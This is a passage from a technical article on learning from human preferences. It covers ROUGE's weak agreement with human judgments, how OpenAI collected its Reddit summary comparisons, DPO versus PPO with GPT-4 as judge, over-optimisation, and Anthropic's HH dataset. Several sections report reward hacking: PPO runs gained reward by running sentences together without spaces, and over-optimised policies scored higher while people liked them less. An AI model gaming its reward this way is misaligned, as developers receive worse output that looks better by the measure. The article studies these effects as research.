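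Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the human ratings. Reinforcement learning with this reward produced summaries that people rated higher than those from systems trained on ROUGE. The reward model also learned better from pairs of summaries, using the same loss as RLHF, than from the raw ratings.

Even ROUGE's agreement with people about whole systems depends on an easy test. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared ROUGE with human judgments of 16 news summarisers from one dataset and 25 from another. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly the share of system pairs that ROUGE and people rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Over all pairs, $\tau$ was 0.45 on the first dataset and 0.73 on the second, so ROUGE ordered about 73% and 87% of the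 pairs the same way people did.

Many of those pairs were far apart in quality, whereas a new paper typically reports an improvement of about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. For systems within 0.5 points of each other, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.0, about what coin tosses would give. This is limited evidence, because sixteen systems make 120 pairs and only about a fifth of them are that close. A correlation of 0.08 therefore means that ROUGE put roughly 13 pairs in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. Deutsch and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more judgments. The result may still matter for preference pairs, which often consist of two summaries from the same model and so are also likely to be close in quality.

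### How OpenAI collected the Reddit comparisons

The Reddit comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues used to test DPO come from an OpenAI project by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who also tested ROUGE thoroughly in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They started with about 3 million Reddit posts with TL;DRs and kept 123,169. They removed posts longer than 512 tokens, topics that general readers would not understand, and TL;DRs shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens. About two-thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships.

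The researchers chose Reddit over the more popular news data partly because the news references were poor. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The researchers checked 20 cases where this preference was strong and found that 13 references left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. The references are "highlights" that news sites often write for people who have already seen the headline, yet ROUGE scores other summaries against them as if they were ideal.

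In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had rewarded summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues put a lot of work into training their labellers. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. New labellers did a paid training round, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

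For each comparison, a labeller first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to say. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions put most weight on whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with labellers in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed the worst performers.

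The project produced 64,832 comparisons, though other published counts are higher, including the 92,858 listed earlier. The summaries came from a changing mix of supervised models, models trained on earlier feedback, and the original posters. According to the paper's breakdown of its final training data, one of the two summaries was the poster's own TL;DR in about 44% of comparisons.

On pairs from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73%. Given the margins of error (2 and 4 points), this difference doesn't show that the labellers were more reliable than the researchers. Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with one another 72%. Random choices would give 50% agreement.

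Agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs and rose to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest ones. Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to spend its budget labelling more pairs once each. Removing the less confident labels, or those from less reliable workers, did not improve the reward model. Some of the disagreement came from haste or misreading, since researchers reached about 95% agreement on pairs they had discussed. Other disagreements involved real trade-offs, such as when labellers split four to three between a summary that covered more of a post but misstated the writer's doubts and an accurate one that missed the main point.

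### ROUGE against the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues tested how well automatic scores predict these choices, using pairs of summaries written by the same model so that a score couldn't do well just by ranking the better model's summaries higher. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method matched a labeller's choice.

| Method | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B human-feedback model |
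|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Amount copied from the post | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.7 |
| Length | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |

On summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. A measure of how much each summary copied from the post did equally well without needing a reference summary. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance.

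ROUGE did poorly in the last column partly because those pairs were harder to judge. Labellers agreed with one another on only about 60% of them, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The reward model also did worse on them than on the supervised samples, but it still matched labellers' choices about as often as they matched one another's, while ROUGE was no longer better than chance.

The models' ROUGE scores were also misleading. On Reddit, the human-feedback models scored slightly lower than the supervised models, although labellers clearly preferred the human-feedback models' summaries. Labellers chose the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model's summaries over the posters' TL;DRs 61% of the time, while they chose those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time.

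A metric can agree with people on ordinary summaries and still make a poor training target, because training favors whatever raises the score. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with best-of-$N$ sampling, which needs no training. They generated $N$ summaries of a post, with $N$ as high as 2,048, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people whether they preferred it to the reference. Selecting by ROUGE helped at first, but quality peaked at a smaller $N$ and a much lower level than with the reward models, then declined.

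The reward model also became unreliable under heavy optimisation. In a separate experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies against an earlier version of it, with progressively weaker penalties for drift. Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With heavier optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the real one fell, until the reward model favoured the summaries that people liked less. ROUGE also stops tracking human preference when optimised, but it does so sooner.

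The reward model also favoured longer summaries. Labellers edited some summaries to improve them, and other people then compared the versions without knowing which was the edit. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time (66% in the paper's appendix). When the edit made it longer, both figures were about 89%. Labellers also somewhat preferred longer summaries, and differences in length accounted for about a third of the larger human-feedback model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

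The reward model could usually detect the kind of error in the Anna and Ben example, though. Given a summary and a copy with the participants' roles reversed, it chose the original 97% of the time.

### Where overlap scores do better

ROUGE became standard because early studies found that it ranked whole systems much as people did. Böhm and colleagues accept this, though they reject ROUGE for training. When Bhandari and colleagues tested metrics on 25 more recent news summarization systems, ROUGE-2 followed human scores more closely than several newer metrics that compare meanings with neural networks, and the ROUGE family also did best on individual summaries.

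However, their way of collecting human scores favoured ROUGE. The researchers split each reference into about ten short facts, and crowd workers marked which of them a summary contained. A summary that covered other facts, however useful, lost marks from both the workers and ROUGE. The result is good evidence that ROUGE measures how much of a reference a summary covers, but little evidence about whether a reader would prefer that summary. The same caution applies to *BenGER* (2026), which reports a correlation of 0.68 between ROUGE and human grades for 45 answers to German legal problems, because its graders also had a reference solution.

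More references can also help, though a Reddit post normally has only one, its TL;DR. People summarise the same text in very different words. When *References Matter* scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same text, the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100 in three datasets. With several references, a good summary has more chances to match one of them. On older summarisers, agreement with human ratings rose steadily as references were added. But ROUGE, when scored by its best match, needed five to ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore, a neural metric, did with one.

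In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) present the strongest evidence in favour of overlap scores. They tested BLEU, a relative of ROUGE from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's word sequences, up to four words long, appear in a reference, and it penalises short texts. On about 900 human-labelled pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, BLEU with five references agreed with users 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer and about 77% for two strong reward models. With a single reference, ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU.

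Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward for reinforcement learning. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the average over four chatbot benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 reached by training with a reward model. Random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so the word matches carried useful information. In a blind comparison on 120 prompts, two of the authors judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as its rival's 67.5% and 52.5% of the time.

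Overlap worked much better on the Arena test than on Reddit, probably in large part because of the references. Strong language models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the Arena references. When a very small model wrote them instead, agreement dropped to 60.9%, below the length rule. The Reddit references were TL;DRs by ordinary users, and people already preferred the summaries from OpenAI's best models to those. The Arena pairs were also easier to judge. They came from different chatbots, often answering questions with a correct answer, and a wrong number or a missing section lowers the overlap. In the Reddit test, both summaries came from the same model.

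When Claude writes the reference, an overlap label is partly an AI label, because the formula gives higher scores to answers that resemble Claude's. That resemblance is a useful signal if Claude's answers are better than both candidates. This success doesn't show that word counting can replace readers regardless of which reference is used.

### Summaries written by language models

Most of the evidence against ROUGE comes from older summarisers, but newer studies mostly find the problem unchanged or worse. In *References Matter*, three students rated summaries of 48 texts in 12 genres. People wrote some of the summaries, and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote the rest. Automatic scores correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of single summaries, and the correlation was generally lower than for older systems. Adding references, which had helped before, made no difference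 or slightly lowered the correlation.

The raters also tended to score the models' summaries above the human references. For example, Claude's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, while the human references averaged 4.54. When summaries are better than the reference, a higher ROUGE score may only mean that a summary is closer to a worse text. Those models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably make this problem more common.

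In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 automatic metrics on seven sets of human ratings, including OpenAI's ratings of Reddit summaries. On the Reddit set, the correlation ($\tau$) between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings was 0.19 for accuracy, 0.29 for coverage and 0.08 for coherence. They describe their approach as reference-free, which suggests that they measured overlap with the post rather than with the TL;DR. If so, the correlations show that copying from the post is a poor guide to quality, but they don't measure how well overlap with the TL;DR predicts it.

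Other methods did not do much better on that set. For accuracy, the best non-LLM metric reached a correlation of 0.38 and the best LLM judge 0.35, so some of the weak correlation must come from the difficulty of the ratings themselves. ROUGE-1 had a high correlation of 0.80 for accuracy on patents, where swapping one technical term for another can change the meaning, but that figure is based on only six models and is not statistically significant.

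Reviews of related tasks find similar gaps. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), which covers the use of language models to describe computer code, reports that a better prompt can produce descriptions people find clearly better while barely changing the overlap scores. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds that many studies of metrics for generated text report conflicting results or no correlation with human judgments. LLM judges do better in that review, but their agreement with people is still low to moderate and varies a lot between methods.

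### Pairs labelled by ROUGE

If a developer labels the Anna and Ben pair with ROUGE, the false summary becomes the chosen response. Training can then succeed perfectly by its own measure and still make the model more likely to mix up who owes whom.

As with AI labels, more data would not fix this, because many of ROUGE's errors follow a pattern. ROUGE repeatedly gives low scores to paraphrases and fails to penalize mistakes that keep the reference's words, and a model trained on enough of these labels will learn the same biases. If ROUGE's errors were random, 57% agreement with readers might be enough, because the errors would tend to cancel out over many pairs and leave a weaker version of the right preference.

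ROUGE would do even worse on pairs that include the poster's own TL;DR. The TL;DR would score 1.0 against itself, so it would win or tie every time. Labellers preferred the large supervised model's summary to the TL;DR in 43% of comparisons, and ROUGE would get nearly all of those wrong. When the TL;DR is compared with summaries from the better human-feedback models, ROUGE would be wrong more often than right.

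ROUGE labels also contain no human judgment beyond the reference summary, which supervised fine-tuning already trains the model to imitate. DPO on pairs labeled this way might still teach the model to avoid some of its own mistakes, but it cannot teach the model that readers would have preferred a different summary to the reference TL;DR.

Success on ROUGE labels would therefore add little to the IMDb result. ROUGE is also unsuitable for grading a model trained on human choices, because a summary that improves on the reference could score lower. So Rafailov and colleagues trained on the labellers' choices and compared the resulting summaries using GPT-4, whose judgments they checked against people's.

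## Reddit summaries: the first test of DPO on human choices

Rafailov and colleagues first used human labels in the Reddit comparisons. They started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which the open-source group CarperAI had already fine-tuned to imitate people's TL;DRs. From this SFT model they trained three others. One used DPO on the labellers' choices, one used PPO with a reward model fitted to those choices, and one imitated the chosen summaries. They also tried best-of-$N$ sampling from the SFT model, using the reward model to pick from up to 128 summaries of each post.

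None of the summaries the labellers compared came from the model being trained with DPO. They were written by the Reddit posters or by OpenAI's similarly trained models, so the preference pairs were off-policy.

GPT-4 graded the summaries. It read each post along with two summaries in random order, one from the model being tested and one by the poster. It then wrote a sentence comparing them and named the better one.

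### The win rates

A model's *temperature* controls how random its choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. DPO's summaries beat the posters' TL;DRs about 61% of the time at temperature 0, compared with about 57% for PPO's. PPO did worse at higher temperatures, sometimes no better than GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's win rate was much more stable.

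Imitating the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model. DPO used the same chosen summaries, so its gain probably came from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

DPO's best win rate also exceeded that of best-of-$N$ sampling, which doesn't rely on PPO's optimisation. But this comparison is weak evidence of how good PPO could be, because best-of-$N$ stays close to the starting model. Picking the best of 128 samples gives a KL divergence from that model of at most $\log 128 - 127/128$, or about 3.9. PPO models in later work on the same data reached between 27 and 29.

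If the test used 256 posts, as a 2024 follow-up by some of the same researchers did, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the four-point lead could be due to chance.

Rafailov and colleagues write that they did not meaningfully tune $\beta$, so the result may understate what DPO can do. However, they set $\beta$ to 0.5 here instead of the 0.1 they used by default elsewhere, which held the policy much closer to the reference model. Perhaps 0.5 was a single informed guess, but the Reddit result is still not quite evidence of how DPO performs with its default settings.

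They also tested the DPO and PPO models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which neither had trained on. GPT-4 judged the summaries using the same prompt, with "news article" in place of "forum post". At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, DPO won 31% and PPO won 23%. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO never used.

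However, both models usually lost to reference summaries of news articles that OpenAI's researchers had already found to be poor. The news test left out the SFT model, so it is unclear whether DPO training on Reddit improved GPT-J's news summaries or just harmed them less than PPO did.

### The check against people

To test whether GPT-4's judgments could substitute for people's, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, who were Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, mainly in computer science. Each judged 25 pairs of summaries labelled only A and B. The researchers excluded one volunteer who finished late from the analysis. One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The table shows how often the other summary won and how often the judges agreed on individual pairs. All figures except the number of judgments are percentages.

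| | DPO (temp. 0.25) | SFT (temp. 0.25) | PPO (temp. 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usable human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with "concise" prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Agreement between two people | 65 | – | 87 |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (concise) with a person | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (simple) with a person | 70 | 77 | 86 |

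People preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of 272 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 / 272}$, or 3.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 64%.

The judgments were not independent, because they covered only 150 pairs of summaries and two people judged most of the pairs. If DPO happened to write a very good summary of one post, both readers would probably choose it, so the second vote would add little information about how DPO does on other posts. With a 58–42 split, two unrelated votes would match 51% of the time, but the volunteers' votes matched 65%. This gives a rough correlation of 0.28 between two votes on the same pair, which widens the interval to about 51–65%.

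Votes by the same person may also be correlated, for example if some readers consistently like shorter summaries. Based on the number of judgments, each volunteer probably worked on only one of the three match-ups. If so, about eleven people judged DPO against PPO, and a correlation of only 0.03 between one person's votes would then lower the bottom of the interval to 50%. The study is decent evidence that DPO's summaries were at least as good as PPO's, but weak evidence that they were better.

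The case that DPO improves on its starting model is stronger. The volunteers preferred PPO to the SFT model 57% of the time. Nobody compared DPO with the SFT model directly, but under the Bradley-Terry model we can multiply the odds of DPO beating PPO by the odds of PPO beating SFT. This gives $(58/42) \times (57/43) \approx 1.8$, or a preference of about 65% for DPO.

### How the prompt changed the winner

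GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries more often than PPO's with only one of the two prompts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had to choose the summary that better covered the most important points of the post, and DPO's win rate was 47%. The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant details and that "a good summary is both precise and concise", and DPO's win rate was 54%. On 150 pairs, both figures are within the margin of error of a tie, so they don't show a clear preference for either method.

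Rafailov and colleagues explain that GPT-4 with the simple prompt tended to pick longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the volunteers'. This was sensible, but it means they used the same human judgments to choose the GPT-4 judge and to validate it. The volunteers' survey had also used the simple prompt's wording, and on that same question people put DPO ahead by 16 points while GPT-4 put it behind by 6.

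On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often with the simple prompt (70%) than with the concise one (67%). A judge can therefore get closer to people's overall win rate while agreeing with them less often on each pair. The paper's main argument for using GPT-4 is that it agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. But people's errors partly cancel out in the average, while one model's errors may all favor the same side. Even with the concise prompt, GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate of 32% against PPO, 11 points below the volunteers' figure.

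An error of that size would matter for the headline claim that DPO's summaries beat the posters' TL;DRs 61% of the time, because only GPT-4 judged that comparison. The volunteers compared models' summaries only with PPO's.

The reasons GPT-4 gave also vary in quality. In one sample post, the writer asks whether a low-calorie pasta is too good to be true. PPO's summary begins with the writer wanting to lose weight, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary for not assuming this. But the post came from r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, so the assumption was reasonable. GPT-4's reason was stronger in another sample, where the question of how the writer could make their parents happy appears three times in PPO's summary.

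Later researchers changed the judge in various ways:

- Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used GPT-3.5 and told it to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence, with no mention of conciseness.
- *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the concise prompt for GPT-4o but counts any summary over 48 words as a loss.
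- *C2-DPO* (2025) reruns DPO on GPT-J with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, and compares the outputs with the summaries that labellers had preferred.
- *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) has GPT-5.1 judge every pair twice, once in each order, so that a habit of picking whichever summary comes first cannot help either side.

If one of these papers reports a win rate of 60% and another reports 70%, the difference may therefore come entirely from the judges. Only comparisons within a paper are much use, and even those can depend on how strongly the judge favours longer outputs.

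### Was PPO a fair baseline?

The original comparison was fair in some respects. Both methods started from the same SFT model and learned from the same labels, and the PPO training used TRLX, a public library. It is less clear whether 57% was close to the best PPO could achieve.

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's original results openly. They trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on OpenAI's Reddit data and listed 25 implementation details, some of them easy to miss. For example, a summary that never reaches the end-of-text marker gets a fixed reward of −1, because the reward model only learned to score complete summaries. Without this rule, PPO would be optimizing for meaningless scores. They also started the critic network from the reward model instead of from scratch.

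GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the TL;DRs nearly 80% of the time. This isn't directly comparable to the 57% from 2023, because the starting model, judge and prompt all differed. PPO's summaries were also longer than the SFT model's, which helped because its win rate rose with length. But PPO beat the SFT model at every length, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

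PPO was not reliable, either. Two of the four training runs with the smallest model drifted far from the reference model, to KL divergences of around 50 and 85. They earned high rewards by running whole sentences together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the TL;DRs less than 20% of the time. A team that did only one run and got one of these could easily conclude that PPO works badly.

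*REBEL* (2024) compares DPO and PPO more directly. It proposes a new reinforcement learning method and uses both as baselines, so there was no obvious reason to favour either. GPT-4 compared the outputs with human-written summaries of 600 posts. The results for the two smaller models are averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | SFT model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4 billion | 24.9% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
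| 2.8 billion | 28.2% | 53.7% | 67.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2% | 68.4% | 77.6% |

PPO led by 9 and 14 points at the two smaller sizes, and results varied by less than 2 points between runs. The comparison at 6.9 billion parameters is weaker than it looks because the last two numbers in that row come from different judges. The PPO figure is from Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 as the judge.

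These results suggest that the 2023 PPO model was a good-faith baseline but a weak example of PPO. With a stronger PPO model, PPO beats DPO. However, PPO also took more training. Huang and colleagues generated a million summaries during PPO training, while their DPO models made a single pass over 92,858 labelled pairs.

Later comparisons may also have been unfair to DPO. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) used the PPO settings that gave the most stable and effective training but left DPO on its defaults. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for DPO as for everything else. To match PPO, they also set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.05, a tenth of the value Rafailov and colleagues had used on the same data.

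Under those settings, Huang and colleagues also checked how well DPO's implicit reward predicted labellers' choices on new pairs. It did worse than an ordinary reward model at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds, although both were trained on the same pairs in the same order. They suspect this is because an ordinary reward model can change a score by adjusting its last layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to express the same difference. The low $\beta$ would make this harder because it requires larger changes in probability.

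Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer a related explanation for the gap. They prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards. They then used the DPO loss to train on the Reddit data in two ways, on the fixed human pairs and on fresh summaries labelled by a reward model. Even with the same loss, the fresh summaries gave better results, so PPO's lead need not be due to PPO's strength as an optimiser. They argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from the same labels than a policy can.

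DPO still learns something useful from human choices. In the *REBEL* experiments, it raised the win rate by 18 to 26 points over the SFT model at every model size. The gain varies a lot between set-ups, though. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), GPT-4 preferred models trained with DPO on the human Reddit labels over their SFT starting points 55.7% of the time in one set of runs and 80.8% in another.

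### When more training makes the summaries worse

In the *REBEL* comparison of 2.8-billion-parameter models, DPO also drifted more than twice as far from the reference model as PPO did, with a KL divergence of 64 against 27. Their reward-model scores were almost the same, but DPO's summaries did worse when GPT-4 judged them. This looks like over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving by its own training measure while the quality of its output declines.

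In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) on the Reddit data. They trained each size with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss, and saved several versions of each model during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with human-written ones.

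As the models drifted further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties for drift, even the largest model usually did best after about a quarter of the training data, and its summaries got worse with further training. The smallest model drifted furthest for a given $\beta$, had the lowest win rates and started to decline almost immediately. IPO limited drift better than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

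A formula from earlier work on over-optimised reward models fitted the results fairly well. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and constants $a$ and $b$, it gives quality as

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

For small $d$, the first term dominates and drift improves the summaries. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, though the rise and fall are much better established.

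This problem is somewhat surprising in DPO. The usual explanation in RLHF is that the policy learns to produce odd texts that the reward model scores too highly, but DPO has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that the preference pairs don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives equal probability. One labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable. The policy can achieve this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each almost nothing and putting nearly all its probability on C, which no labeller has read. Human labels contain many such disagreements. Real networks don't choose freely among these solutions, so the example only shows that the loss permits the failure. In the researchers' toy simulation with one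 labelled pair, DPO did shift substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Length is part of the problem. The implicit reward tracked summary length much more closely in the smaller models than in the larger ones, as if the smaller models had learned little except that labellers like longer summaries. But adding a length correction to the DPO loss did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

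For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. A falling probability for the chosen summaries was not a warning sign either, since win rates at first improved as it fell. To find the peak in win rate, a developer therefore has to generate summaries during training and have a person or a model compare them.

These results also suggest that the choice of $\beta = 0.5$ in the 2023 experiment, though described as barely tuned, may have contributed a good deal to DPO's success. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, which protects against over-optimisation. A similar setting might also have helped the DPO models in later comparisons, which were allowed to drift, or did drift, much further from the reference model.

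### Using the strength of a preference

OpenAI's data include ratings of individual summaries on a seven-point scale. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, used them to bring back the strength of preference that ordinary DPO ignores. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset $\Delta$ from the margin in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - \Delta\Big)$$

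For the Reddit summaries, the offset $\Delta$ was the logarithm of the difference between the two ratings. If the ratings differ by one point, the offset is $\log 1 = 0$ and the loss is the same as in DPO. If they differ by six points, the offset is $\log 6 \approx 1.8$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy has to change the odds between the two summaries by a factor 36 times as large to reach the same loss as with no offset.

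Amini and colleagues used the same fine-tuned GPT-J as the 2023 experiment, with posts from two relationship forums. On 100 test posts, GPT-4 on average preferred both the DPO and ODPO summaries to the human-written ones at temperatures up to 0.5. This result, from a separate team, supports the original DPO finding, although the judge was again GPT-4.

The evidence that the offset helps is weaker. In direct comparisons, ODPO beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time as the temperature rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. With 100 posts, the standard error of each figure is about five percentage points, so only the 62% clearly differs from a tie. Amini and colleagues report that ODPO did significantly better than DPO at temperature 0 when GPT-4 compared both with the human-written summaries, but ODPO won only 51% of the direct comparisons at that temperature. The ratings may well contain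 information that DPO doesn't use, but a test on 100 posts is too small to show how much that information helps.

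## Dialogue: the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset

The second human-labelled dataset Rafailov and colleagues used was HH, about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot replies from the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI had closely trained the labellers for its Reddit dataset, whereas Anthropic mostly let its labellers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful.

### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

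For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork to chat with language models. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

There were two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything a text-based assistant could do and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* reply.

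Red-teaming workers picked the more harmful of two replies, so a developer who wants a harmless model has to treat the other reply as the chosen response. That reply is only less harmful, and both may be bad. Each conversation also continued from the more harmful reply, so its later turns follow earlier bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue from the better reply.

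Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Reward models trained mainly on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Even so, *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that a model trained on both was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone.

Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, at three stages of the project:

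| Source of replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial model, before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), picked by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

These rounded counts add up to 162,000, slightly fewer than in the public release. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

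### How reliable the labels are

The researchers chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing, assuming that people who wrote interesting messages would also judge replies well. They did not filter workers by how often their choices matched anyone else's. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data by then.

Bai and colleagues later checked roughly 320 of the comparisons and agreed with their workers about 63% of the time. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's Reddit data was 73% or more. The 320 comparisons may have been unusually hard, because a reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

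A simple model gives a sense of how many labels might be wrong. Suppose a researcher and a worker each pick the better reply with probability $p$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63$$

which gives $p \approx 0.755$. About a quarter of the labels would then favour the worse reply.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found a similar share with a different method. They trained ten reward models on the same HH pairs in different random orders and, for each pair, averaged the models' gaps between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. In about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected reply scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label.

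GPT-4 also relabeled the validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap, 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gap. In one pair with almost no gap, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine, and the assistant just asks what kind in both replies. In a pair with a very large gap, the assistant refuses to give out a singer's home address in the chosen reply and offers an address in the rejected one.

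The doubtful labels affect training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models only on the pairs with the most negative gaps. These models did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels of those pairs improved the models.

This is good evidence that many HH labels conflict with what most judges would choose, but the 25% is not an error rate. If 70% of people prefer one reply, 30% of honest labels will favour the other, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set, and it may share some biases with the reward models, such as a preference for longer replies.

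Some faults would not show up as disagreement. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

### DPO on single-turn prompts

Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model that wrote the replies, so they could not use it as the reference model. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which had no chat training, to imitate the chosen replies, and then trained it with DPO.

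Each test conversation had a single user message. GPT-4 compared each model's reply with the reply marked as chosen in the dataset. The alternatives to DPO were the original Pythia with two example conversations in its prompt, the imitation model, and best-of-128 sampling from the imitation model.

DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the chosen replies. It did as well as best-of-128 or better, without generating 128 replies to every question. It also reached its best win rate fairly early in training. The paper plots these win rates without giving exact figures, so the size of DPO's lead is hard to state. The imitation model learned from the same chosen replies, so DPO probably did better because it also learned from the contrast with rejected replies, as with the Reddit summaries.

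Some of the chosen replies are poor, which makes beating them less impressive. In one example, a user asks for help writing an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. In the chosen reply, the assistant doubts that it can write an essay and asks what the main points should be. The DPO model writes a long paragraph of history, and GPT-4 picks it as the better reply.

### Best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO

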